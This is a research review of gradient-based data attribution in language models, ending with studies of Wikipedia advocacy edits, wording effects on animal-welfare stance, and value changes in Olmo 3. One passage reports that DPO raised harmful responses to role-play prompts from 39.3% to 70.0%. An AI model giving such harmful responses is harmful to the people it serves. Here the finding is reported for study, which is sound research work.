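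Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by a median of 0.3. Phenomena that linguists class together, such as different kinds of agreement, shared 11.7% of their influential sentences on average, compared with 5.8% for phenomena in different classes. Gradients can therefore group texts by an abstract property even when the models have no labels for it.

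Deleting 2.5% of the data had a clear effect here, whereas deleting up to 25% had little effect on most of the assistant habits that Rosser and Lee studied. One likely reason is that Dai and colleagues trained from random weights, so their models couldn't have learned the grammar earlier. The effects were also largest where the models had barely learned the rule, with two of the biggest falls on phenomena where the original models got only 31% and 55% of pairs right. The test pairs came from the same templates as the queries, so some of the loss may reflect those templates more than the grammar in general.

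### Comparing influence with text similarity

Two studies seem to contradict each other on how far gradients agree with ordinary text similarity. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) reports significant agreement, while *GradientSpace* reports a poor correlation.

Anders and colleagues gave 100 prompts to six small language models and used each prompt with the model's response as a query. For every query, they ranked 100,000 training documents once by BM25 and once by the size of the EK-FAC score. For OLMo 2 1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. The overlap varied widely by query, from almost identical rankings to nothing in common.

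Influence scores recovered BM25's top documents better than BM25 recovered the most influential ones. Of the top 100 documents by BM25, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential, while 28% of the 100 most influential were among BM25's top 1,000. In another test, which mixed top documents with random ones, EK-FAC scored one of BM25's top documents above a random document about 83% of the time. BM25 did the same for the most influential documents only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anders and colleagues propose choosing candidates with BM25 and then ranking them by influence. This would save a lot of computation, but the 63% result suggests that the first step would lose many influential documents.

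The *GradientSpace* test used different texts and methods from the study by Anders and colleagues. It measured text similarity with embeddings of short sentences instead of word matching, and its LoRA gradients had no curvature correction. It also looked at the correlation across all the pairs, whereas Anders and colleagues looked mainly at the top of a ranking.

Curvature correction may account for much of the disagreement. When Anders and colleagues replaced EK-FAC with plain gradient dot products, the overlap in the top 100 fell from 11% to 1%. If the scores were normally distributed, these overlaps would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.25. The second would look poor on a scatter plot. Real influence scores have far more extreme values than this assumes, so these correlations only illustrate the scale of the difference.

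Grosse and colleagues saw something similar in their 810-million-parameter model. The passages EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those ranked highest by plain dot products had no noticeable connection with it. In small models, then, a better estimate of influence brings out more shared wording. Part of the difference may come from a few passages with very large gradients.

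*GradientSpace* also clustered 12,000 fine-tuning examples by their gradients, and the most distinctive words in each cluster suggest that vocabulary still affects the grouping without curvature correction. One cluster had "stock", "market" and "tax". Another had "little", "girl", "mom", "Lily" and "Tom", typical of the children's stories in the data. A third had "function" and "return" along with "price" and "calculate", so it seems to mix programming and finance. We can't tell from a list of words whether the examples in that cluster were similar because of their vocabulary or because they required the same kind of calculation.

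## Shared subject matter, format and task

Two texts with few words in common may still involve the same operation, such as working out a percentage or correcting a sentence. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested whether influence depends on such shared operations in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked whether a language model solves simple mathematical problems by retrieving answers from its pretraining data or by applying methods it learned there.

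### Questions that need the same procedure

Ruis and colleagues studied two Command R models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones. Half of the mathematical questions required finding the slope of the line between two points. The rest were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The researchers used each full answer, including its working, as a query. They then used EK-FAC to score 5 million passages against each query. The passages were 512 tokens each, sampled from the data both models had trained on.

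This gave every query a list of 5 million scores. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the lists for each pair of queries. A high correlation means passages that help the model with one query tend to help it with the other.

The correlation is closely related to gradient similarity. Let q and q′ be the gradients of two queries, and let C be the covariance of the passages' gradients. The covariance of the two lists of scores is then

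q · H⁻¹ C H⁻¹ q′.

If C is roughly proportional to H, which many approximations of the Hessian assume, this reduces to a multiple of q · H⁻¹ q′. The correlation between the lists is then about equal to the curvature-corrected cosine between the two questions.

Questions that needed the same procedure had positively correlated scores in three of the four combinations of model and task. The correlations were strongest for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation, nor did most pairs of mathematical questions from different tasks. Sharing a broad subject can't explain this pattern, because slopes and linear equations are both mathematics.

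Shared wording is a more serious alternative explanation, since questions about slopes look alike. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. In the individual pairs they examined, some of the correlation seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps, but most from the procedure.

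The experiment doesn't separate the procedure from a narrow topic, though, because every question that needs the slope formula is also about slopes. A question about a car's average speed between two moments could separate them. It needs the same calculation, a difference divided by a difference, but doesn't mention lines or points.

The highest-ranked passages also differed between factual and mathematical questions. The top 500 passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. Some of these passages were in Spanish or Portuguese, so they can't have ranked highly just because they shared words with the query. For mathematical questions, the answer turned up twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. But a search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the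 20 arithmetic questions, all in passages outside the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing from the data.

Passages that explained how to calculate a slope ranked highly for the slope questions. A passage that gave the method as a formula or code was among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. One of these passages was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line through any two points.

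Passages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common near the top of the mathematical rankings as in the sample, and passages from other sources of code were about twice as common. Both were also over-represented at the bottom, among the passages that made the answers less likely. The size of a score therefore seems to depend on the kind of text, and its sign on something else. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the size and sign of scores for questions with no known answer.

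These results are estimates of influence on the pretrained model, which nobody retrained without the high-scoring passages. Ruis and colleagues did test removal on fine-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that removing the most influential examples lowered its accuracy more than removing random examples or examples chosen by plain gradient similarity. They acknowledge that their sample covers only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on rare passages outside it, but they think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers.

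### Topics and formats across a corpus

Ruis and colleagues found the influential passages first and then described what they had in common. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted documents into categories before scoring them. They used classifiers that assign a web document one of 24 topics, such as literature or health, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial, which gives 576 combinations. They took up to 10,000 documents for each combination from the pretraining data of OLMo 3 7B, 5.7 million in total.

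Matlin and colleagues used four multiple-choice tests as queries. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge contains science questions that require reasoning. The other two are the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They scored every document against each test with TrackStar and averaged the scores within each cell. They then rescaled the 576 averages for each test to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

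SocialIQA differed most from the other tests. Documentation, which includes technical manuals and source code, was the most helpful format for the other three, with average scores of 1.97 to 2.40. For SocialIQA, documentation scored 0.44, and the most helpful format was customer support, at 1.07. Literature and social life were helpful topics for SocialIQA but unhelpful for the rest.

The contrast between social and STEM subjects was clearer for reasoning than for knowledge. Literature favoured SocialIQA over ARC-Challenge the most, by 0.91, while travel, science and software development favoured ARC-Challenge. Between the social science and STEM parts of MMLU, the largest difference was for software development, which favoured STEM by 0.63. Crime and law favoured social science by 0.46, and politics favoured it by 0.38.

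Subject matter alone doesn't explain the overall pattern. SocialIQA's 576 scores correlated at most 0.22 with those of any other test, including the social-science part of MMLU. The other three tests' scores correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.86. (The paper gives the lower end as 0.53 in two places and 0.76 in two others, but its other statistics fit 0.53.) Scores for social-science questions therefore correlated more strongly with scores for physics or computing questions than with scores for questions about everyday social behavior. One likely reason is that ARC-Challenge and MMLU both consist of exam questions, while SocialIQA's questions are short stories about people.

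Much of the result depends on a single cell, which contains documents about literature in the customer support format. These are mostly short exchanges, such as book club questions and answers. The cell scored 16.0 for SocialIQA and −7.31 and −5.75 for the two parts of MMLU. Since a topic's score is an average over 24 formats, this cell adds 16.0/24, or 0.67, to SocialIQA's score for literature. It also contributes 0.67 of SocialIQA's 1.07 score for customer support.

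Matlin and colleagues say the low correlations show that the effect doesn't come from one cell. But a correlation is sensitive to extreme values, and this cell accounts for 44% of the squared deviation in SocialIQA's scores (16.0² = 256 of 576). By a rough calculation, leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the two parts of MMLU to between 0.3 and 0.6. SocialIQA would probably still be the least similar of the four. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the cells, its average correlation stayed 0.23 to 0.76 below that of the other three.

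Each cell contributes the same number of documents, so its average score does not reflect how common those documents are in the full corpus. Only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion classified documents are customer-support documents on literature. A high average for this cell means that a typical document in it would help, but the model may have learned little from such a small set. These documents are also only a few hundred tokens long, and scaling gradients to unit length can favour short texts.

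Matlin and colleagues tested the scores with machine unlearning, which trains a model to become worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones. For SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents reliably caused a larger drop in accuracy. Both sets had the same topic, so the scores must contain information beyond topic. The evidence for a larger drop was weak on the STEM part of MMLU, and the difference was not significant on the social-science part. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones.

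This method can only show differences between categories the researchers chose in advance. The grid has a cell for essays about politics, but it doesn't separate essays that defend a policy from those that attack it, so their opposite effects could cancel in the average.

### Finding groups without a query

A query can find causes only for behaviour a researcher has thought to look for. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) instead starts from the training data and looks for directions that many gradients share. The data were 5,000 instruction-response pairs covering arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, programming, creative writing and other tasks. Rosser used them to fine-tune Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with LoRA, which added 2.2 million trainable weights in 136 small modules.

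The method begins with the gradient of each example. EK-FAC provides the main directions of curvature in each module, and Rosser keeps the 50 with the highest curvature. The gradient's component along each one is then divided by the square root of the curvature λ, with a small damping constant ε:

corrected component = (component along the direction) / √(λ + ε).

Each example now has 50 numbers for each of the 136 modules, or 6,800 in all, and Rosser scales this vector to unit length.

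Next comes sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions, called atoms, that can be combined to approximate every example's vector. If ĝᵢ is the vector for example i and dⱼ is atom j, then

ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ is the amount of atom j in example i. A penalty keeps most of these amounts at zero, so each example uses only a few of the 500 atoms. Ordinary clustering puts each example in one group, but here an example can use several atoms. A bulleted list of programming tips, for instance, might use one atom for lists and another for code.

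The strength of the penalty determines how specific the atoms are. With the penalty Rosser chose, the typical atom appeared in about 100 examples. A penalty ten times weaker produced atoms that appeared in about 2,500 examples, half the dataset. A penalty ten times stronger removed all the atoms.

To check whether an atom represents a real group, Rosser takes the 20 examples that use it most and averages the cosine between every pair of their gradients:

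coherence = average of cos(g(A), g(B)) over all pairs.

This step uses the full gradients, without curvature correction, so a high score can't be an artefact of the compression.

Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5. They corresponded to short factual answers (0.725), grammar editing (0.672), yes-or-no classification (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and classification into several categories (0.614). Another 38 had a coherence between 0.1 and 0.5, and the other 457 were below 0.1. Rosser concludes from the clearest atoms that gradients group examples by how the model responds rather than by the response's topic.

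An atom can also be converted back into a change in the model's weights. Rosser did this for five atoms, adding or subtracting each at five strengths and testing each modified model on 100 questions. About 60 of the questions invited the behaviour and about 40 were neutral. A simple pattern-matching program detected the behaviour in the responses. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across the ten settings.

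| Behaviour | Coherence | Original rate | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Block of code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Request for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted list | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered list | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is the strongest evidence that an atom can represent a specific behaviour. The decreases are weaker evidence, because a change large enough to damage the model can remove almost any behaviour. Rosser notes that the model lost coherence at high strengths of the yes-or-no atom. The experiment also compares each modified model only with the original, so it doesn't show how often a random change of the same size would have a similar effect.

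### Are the groups really tasks?

The dataset favours Rosser's conclusion because it contains instructions for many different tasks, so task is one of the main ways in which its examples differ. Rosser acknowledges this and suggests that more natural data might give different atoms. The conclusion also rests on a small minority of the atoms, since Rosser describes most of the 500 as noise or overly broad mixtures. Some of those atoms might reflect topic, or nothing a person would recognise.

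An atom with low coherence isn't necessarily noise. Rosser finds the atoms after correcting for curvature but measures coherence without the correction, and two gradients can be similar in one case and unrelated in the other. The atom for bulleted lists had a coherence of only 0.103 but the largest effect on behaviour.

The clearest atoms may also reflect the form of the responses. Short factual answers, yes-or-no answers, sums and category labels are often only a word or a number, and the yes-or-no examples share the same few words. In grammar editing, a few corrections probably account for most of the gradient. So in all five cases, the gradient probably comes from a few tokens that serve the same function in every example. A response of several paragraphs contains many kinds of prediction, which would make high cosine similarity between gradients less likely, even for two examples of the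 same task.

Some atoms also reflected topic. One had answers about science and mathematics (0.205), and another had code for databases and websites (0.096). Rosser named the atoms by reading their top 20 examples. A stronger test would label every example by both topic and task, then measure which label better predicts the atoms each example uses.

Two results come closer to moral content, but neither is clearly about values. One atom groups persuasive and argumentative writing (0.146), but that is a type of task, and its description doesn't indicate whether the examples take the same side on any issue. Rosser labels two other atoms as refusal, but in these examples the assistant is asking for missing information rather than refusing a harmful request, as when a user says "correct this sentence" without giving the sentence.

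### The same problems solved by two teachers

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, clustered gradients from data that all shared the same subject and task. They wanted a model to use different strategies when it makes several attempts at a mathematical problem, so they needed to sort its training data by strategy. They tested the clustering on solutions to the same set of problems by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They computed each solution's gradient in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed it by random projection, and clustered the results without using labels for which model wrote each solution.

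The clusters matched the two models that wrote the solutions almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 98.7%. (F1 combines the share of a cluster's solutions that came from the matching model with the share of that model's solutions that are in the cluster.) The strongest difference was in how each model writes. If the gradients had mostly reflected the mathematical content, the clusters would have contained algebra or geometry solutions by both models.

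That difference could lie in the reasoning, the layout or a few favourite phrases. Rosser cites the result as evidence that gradient clusters recover functional groups, but grouping by style would explain it equally well. Testing whether BM25 can separate the two authors would help distinguish between these explanations.

Wu and colleagues then clustered NuminaMath, a mathematical dataset with no such labels, and trained models to treat each cluster as a separate mode. When they drew half of the attempts from each mode, the chance that at least one attempt was right rose by up to 10%. They don't say what distinguished the clusters. In an earlier experiment with number puzzles, even a random division of the data sometimes helped, though less than a division by search strategy, so better results alone don't show that a cluster corresponds to a strategy.

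### Comparing losses under small changes to the weights

The loss kernel measures a similar relationship without calculating a separate gradient for each text. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, sample many slightly changed versions of a trained model and record the loss on each input every time. The kernel is the covariance of two inputs' losses over these samples:

K(A, B) = Cov[L(A, θ), L(B, θ)].

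A high covariance between the losses on A and B means that weight changes which make the model worse on A also tend to make it worse on B. Weights are more likely to be sampled if they are close to the trained ones and have a low training loss. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses gives a correlation between −1 and 1.

For small changes, the loss kernel is almost the same as gradient similarity. If δ is the change in the weights, the loss on A changes by about g(A) · δ, so

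K(A, B) ≈ g(A) · Σ g(B),

where Σ is the covariance of the sampled changes. If the changes were equally large in every direction, this would be a multiple of the plain dot product. But the sampling avoids large steps in steep directions, because they would raise the training loss. If the loss is roughly quadratic,

Σ ≈ (βH + γI)⁻¹,

where H is the Hessian of the total training loss, β is how strongly the sampling favours a low loss, and γ is how strongly it favours weights near the trained ones. This has the same form as the damped inverse Hessian in an influence function. The loss kernel can also capture effects that the approximation misses, since it uses the actual losses.

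Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide numbers modulo 97, where results wrap around after 96. The kernel separated addition from division, with a small third group for divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero. But the researchers had given the two operations separate sets of input tokens to encourage the model to develop independent mechanisms, so the result doesn't show whether the kernel grouped examples by task or by vocabulary.

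The other test used Inception-v1, a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The kernel's groupings largely matched WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. It separated animals from objects, and divided animals into groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Individual images also often shared features such as texture, colour or room layout with their nearest neighbours. For example, a fluffy coat was close to fluffy animals. Neither experiment involved ordinary language.

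### Groups of individual tokens

The text methods discussed so far compare whole documents or responses. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) clusters the gradients of individual tokens instead.

One study takes 10,000 tokens that the smallest model in the open Pythia family predicted correctly with a probability above about 0.9, and computes a gradient for each. Gradients for such confident predictions are small, but scaling them to unit length removes differences in size. The study then sorts the tokens into 400 clusters.

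In most of the clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for similar reasons. A few clusters were more abstract. In one, the model continued number sequences, so the predicted tokens differed but followed the same rule.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, studied a much larger set of tokens with a method related to the loss kernel. They also sample small changes to the weights, but they compare the loss on a token with the behaviour of each attention head, one of the units that make up an attention block. For head C, the token's susceptibility is

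χ(C) = −Cov[φ(C, θ), ℓ(θ) − L(θ)],

where φ is a number that describes the head's behaviour, ℓ is the loss on that token in its context, and L is the average loss. A token's susceptibilities for all the heads form a vector. Two tokens have similar vectors if their predictions depend on the heads in similar ways.

Gordon and colleagues calculated these vectors for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. The tokens came from 13 sources, including web pages, legal documents, scientific papers and code. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and found 510 clusters, which are sets of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the set.

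The clusters often separated different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication were in a different cluster from asterisks that mark italics, as were slashes in fractions from slashes in dates or web addresses. Other clusters contained different tokens because they had the same role, such as variable names after a multiplication sign or prepositions after passive verbs. A few clusters contained tokens with related meanings, such as months and seasons.

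Two of the clusters are relevant to whether gradient similarity reflects values. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after the subject of a sentence. All four have the same grammatical role, although "should" and "must" often express a moral judgement and "will" usually doesn't. The other cluster contains both "True" and "False", so tokens with opposite meanings can be neighbours when they are answers to the same kind of question. A model this small may have little representation of moral views, so larger models could behave differently.

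Two checks suggest that the clusters are more than an artefact of the method. About half of them (50.8%) matched features found in a Pythia model with five times as many weights by sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler parts. Tokens from the same cluster also stayed close together in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But clustering those larger models directly produced fewer groups (241 to 358). Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, so the smaller number doesn't mean that these models make fewer distinctions.

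### How the choice of unit and data affects the groups

A method that compares single tokens can hardly find a group of essays with the same moral view. A token's gradient reflects one prediction, such as the closing bracket after a function or the word "wrong" after "slavery was". A document's gradient combines the gradients of hundreds of predictions, most of which have different roles. The similarity between two documents then reflects whatever recurs throughout both, such as topic, layout, style or stance. In very short responses, the token and the document are nearly the same unit, which may be why one-word answers formed some of Rosser's clearest groups.

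Matlin and colleagues averaged scores over thousands of documents because individual scores were too noisy. This made differences between topics and formats visible, but it hid any differences among the documents averaged together.

The choice of data matters just as much, because clustering finds the largest differences within a particular set. Suppose each text's gradient has a task part of length 3, a topic part of length 2 and a stance part of length 1, all perpendicular. Opposite stances point in opposite directions, while different tasks or topics are unrelated. Every gradient then has length √14, and the cosines are:

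| What two texts share | Same stance | Opposite stance |
|---|---|---|
| Task and topic | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Task only | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Topic only | 0.36 | 0.21 |

How texts cluster by gradient depends on which other texts are in the collection, even though each text's gradient stays the same. In a collection of essays, summaries and translations on many topics, the gradients of texts with the same task have cosines of at least 0.57, and those of texts with different tasks have cosines of at most 0.36, so the texts will cluster by task. If the collection contains only essays, the largest gap is between pairs on the same topic (at least 0.86) and pairs on different topics (at most 0.71), so they will cluster by topic. If all the essays are about factory farming, they differ only in stance, so they will cluster into attacks and defences.

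Real gradients also contain much that is unique to each text, which could hide a small stance component even when task and topic are fixed. Style is another problem, as the two sets of mathematical solutions show. If one language model wrote all the attacks on factory farming and another wrote all the defences, the gradients might separate the essays perfectly by author, which would look the same as a division by values.

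## Texts that take a moral stance

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a research group concerned with animal welfare, has done two studies of what language models learn from texts about the treatment of animals. In one, the group used gradient attribution to trace the influence of advocates' writing. In the other, it started with gradient attribution, found the scores unstable, and instead measured the effects of training directly.

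### Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. The volunteers, one of whom is Gnauck, had made 125 edits across 115 pages. The researchers wrote 80 queries about welfare, such as "What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?", and 90 about other aspects of the same companies and people, such as how many stores the supermarket has.

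They first used TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B. They took 36 welfare sections from 31 of the pages and paired each with another section of the same article, such as the company's history or finances. If the type of section made no difference to the ranking, welfare sections would fill half of the top places. These sections filled 68.0% of the top five places for welfare queries and 51.7% for the other queries, and the second figure isn't significantly different from half. In the top 15, the shares were 63.7% and 48.3%.

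The researchers also used MAGIC, which follows each document's effect through a training run. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 welfare sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages, using five different document orders. In every run, the ten documents with the most influence on the welfare queries all came from the advocates. For the other queries, four to six of the top ten did. The researchers checked MAGIC's predictions by leaving out five subsets of the documents, and the predicted order of the effects matched the measured order in all ten runs (five for each set of queries).

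Finally, they fine-tuned one model on the welfare sections alone and another on the random passages alone, then measured each model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token). Lower perplexity means better predictions. On the welfare sections, the model trained on them had a perplexity of 8.4, which was 29% lower than the original model's 11.9 and 32% lower than the 12.4 of the model trained on random passages.

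According to the methods section, the researchers ran this last test on the same two sets of text they had used for training, although the abstract describes the welfare text as held-out (not used in training). If the methods section is right, each model's better predictions could come partly from memorising particular sentences, so the result is weaker evidence that the model had learned anything general about welfare.

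### What the controls rule out

The TrackStar experiment rules out some simple explanations. If the advocates' sections ranked highly because they were longer or better written, they should have ranked highly for both sets of queries. The company's name can't explain the difference either, because both sections in a pair come from an article about the same company.

Names may still matter. The welfare share would be close to half even if a question about a supermarket's stores brought up both sections from that supermarket's article. The MAGIC experiment could have shown an effect of names, since its random passages mostly had nothing to do with the companies. The advocates' sections were slightly more influential on the general queries, significantly so in four of the five runs, but the difference was 6 to 30 times smaller than for welfare queries. However, the ranking combines all the queries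 in a set, and a section about one supermarket shares a name with only a few of them but the subject of welfare with all 80.

Neither experiment separates the subject of welfare from attitudes towards it. All the welfare documents came from advocates, and the comparison documents were about something else. No document defended battery cages or argued that welfare rules do more harm than good. In the earlier three-essay example, the defence of factory farming had a cosine of 0.8 with the attack on it, while a text on an unrelated subject would have a cosine of zero. If gradients behave like that, a collection of essays in favour of factory farming would also have dominated the results for welfare queries.

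The queries ask about a company's policy or consist of a name followed by "animal welfare", so they don't express a stance either. Because the published examples don't include answers, the query gradient presumably reflects how well the model predicts words such as "welfare" and "cage free eggs". The researchers say that TrackStar goes beyond keyword overlap, but they don't compare it with BM25 or any other keyword search.

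The rankings also suggest that the scores followed factual content. In several runs, the most influential documents included a section on a restaurant group's commitment to phase out eggs from battery cages and one on a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Short statements of a politician's position were among the least influential. The queries are mostly about policies and practices, so it makes sense that concrete facts would help more than opinions.

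### Have the edits shaped models' values?

The study's subtitle is *How Wikipedia advocacy shapes LLM values*, but its abstract ends with a more modest claim, that the edits affect how models handle the topics the edits address. The results support something close to that claim, at least for models fine-tuned on the edits. They don't show that a model became more sympathetic to animals. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation. They also suggest that welfare texts by other authors could separate the advocates' framing from the subject. That would help, but a newspaper reporter might share the advocates' sympathies, so the comparison also needs texts by writers who clearly disagree with them.

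It is unclear how much of a moral stance the edits take. In a discussion of *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study, one reader objected that the plan conflicts with Wikipedia's duty to be neutral. The reply was that the volunteers use neutral language and cite reliable sources. If so, their values show mainly in which facts they add. A model could learn from these edits that a restaurant chain broke a promise about eggs without learning that breaking it was wrong. It might also mention welfare more often, which would matter to advocates even if its moral judgements stayed the same.

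Brazilek and colleagues also argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models. They estimate that the effect on those models would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiments, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and other sources repeat the same facts. But they calculate this from the sizes of the pretraining datasets, while the effects they measured came from fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of them written by the advocates. If each of the advocates' 118 sections had 300 tokens and counted nine times, they would make up about 2 parts in 100 million of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. The edits could still have some influence on a commercial model, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much.

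### Why the second study gave up attribution

Brazilek and Dunn wanted to know which features of writing about animals change a model's stance. They abandoned two approaches, which had different faults, before settling on a third.

MAGIC was unstable on pairs of passages that differed in one linguistic feature, as described earlier. Checks that left out subsets of the data also gave inconsistent results across training orders. For indirect questions about welfare, one training order produced numerical failures at three of the four dataset sizes. The paper's introduction lists TrackStar alongside MAGIC as a method with this weakness, but the paper reports tests only of MAGIC.

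Brazilek and Dunn's other attempt, the fine-tuning test described earlier, was the one that confused stance with vocabulary. That test measured perplexity and didn't use gradient attribution, so its failure doesn't show that gradients confuse the two. The failure is relevant to the Wikipedia study, whose perplexity test Brazilek and Dunn cite as an example of the problem. MAGIC may have the same problem, because it estimates changes in the loss on a query, and a model can get better at predicting a question about welfare without changing its view.

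Brazilek and Dunn attribute MAGIC's success in the Wikipedia study to the size of the contrast. A section on cage-free eggs and a random passage on another topic have very different gradients, while two versions of one sentence have nearly the same gradient. This fits the idea that topic affects a gradient much more than subtler properties do. But most of their pairs don't differ in stance. A passage in the first person and the same passage in the third person express the same view, so the difference between their gradients doesn't show how strongly gradients reflect values. Pairing an attack on factory farming with a defence of it might have produced a much more stable difference.

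### Assertive and evaluative wording

For their final experiment, Brazilek and Dunn used 1,000 pairs of passages of about 140 characters each, with 100 pairs for each of ten linguistic features. The pairs covered 100 topics, such as fishing, laboratory animals and pets. One pair concerns an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft. The passage with moral vocabulary says there is a moral duty to free the animal and calls neglect a form of cruelty. The other passage says there is a protocol for removing trapped animals, which might otherwise block or contaminate the shaft.

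They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B separately on the 100 passages with each feature and the 100 without it, using five random seeds. With two models, this made 200 fine-tuned versions. Each version then scored the 50 pairs of matched answers described earlier:

preference = average log-probability per token of the answer that favours animals − the same average for the other answer.

Before fine-tuning, the preference was 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Llama's value means that it gave tokens in the answer favouring animals about 2.2 times the probability, on average, of those in the other answer. For each feature, the table shows the preference after training on passages with the feature minus the preference after training on passages without it.

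| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative wording | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
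| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Writing in the first person had no significant effect on either model. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from texts that assert it, but learns only the scene from texts that describe a scene. They advise people who write about animal welfare to state their views openly.

A positive number in the table doesn't always mean that training made a model more favourable to animals. For example, passages with emotion words lowered Llama's preference from 0.774 to 0.656, but passages without them lowered it to 0.485. Only three features (moral vocabulary, evaluative wording and severe harm) raised Llama's preference above its starting point. Mistral's preference was more stable and ended above its starting point for seven features, though only moral vocabulary raised it by much, to 0.753.

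The effects are also less certain than the significance tests suggest. The five seeds change the training run but reuse the same passages and test items, so they don't show whether another 100 passages would give the same result. Moreover, certainty and hedging are nearly opposites, so one would expect them to have opposite effects. On Llama their effects are nearly equal and opposite, but on Mistral hedging had a clear effect and certainty almost none.

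It is also unclear whether the models learned a moral position. The published example of evaluative wording praises a crew member's "impressive quick action" in freeing the animal, which is a judgement of the worker's competence. In the example of certainty, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that there is an animal in the shaft. Neither example takes a position on how people should treat animals. If the other passages are similar, these two features raised Llama's preference without any such position in the text.

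Style could explain this, because the test answers that favour animals tend to be more declarative than the others, and a model trained on confident sentences may come to prefer them. Training on equally confident passages that defend cages would test this. Style would explain the effect if this training also raised the preference for answers that favour animals, whereas a lower preference would mean the models were learning the stance.

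The preference score could also help gradient methods. It is the difference between two answers with almost the same vocabulary, so its gradient would be a contrastive query for stance. Brazilek and Dunn ran MAGIC on questions about welfare but don't report using it with this score.

### How Olmo 3's values changed in training

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* studies many values together in Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released its training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. The paper uses "values" broadly to mean any consideration that shapes a response to a subjective question, including playfulness, luxury and sensitivity to mental health.

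The project put 43,960 questions to the model, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. For every question, Claude 4 Opus had written example responses ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour of each value. Another language model compared Olmo's response with these examples to decide which value it favoured more. A Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players, turned the results into a score s for each value:

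probability that value i wins against value j = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)).

Olmo's values changed most during supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), and little during the final stage, reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, made Olmo safer. Values such as responsiveness to trauma rose in the ranking, probably because the data included examples written for safety. DPO, the next stage, trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. It reversed part of the safety gain. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that DPO had a similar effect on a group of harmful role-play prompts, raising the rate of harmful responses from 39.3% to 70.0%.

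Much of the change in values was a change in how often the model refused. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the example responses that most favoured the value were consistently refusals, so a model that refuses more often will seem to hold all of these values more strongly. To reduce this problem, the researchers wrote a second set of questions and example responses without refusals. The changes in values were still correlated with refusal, but less strongly, which suggests that safety-related values also change together for other reasons.

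### Tracing the changes to the data

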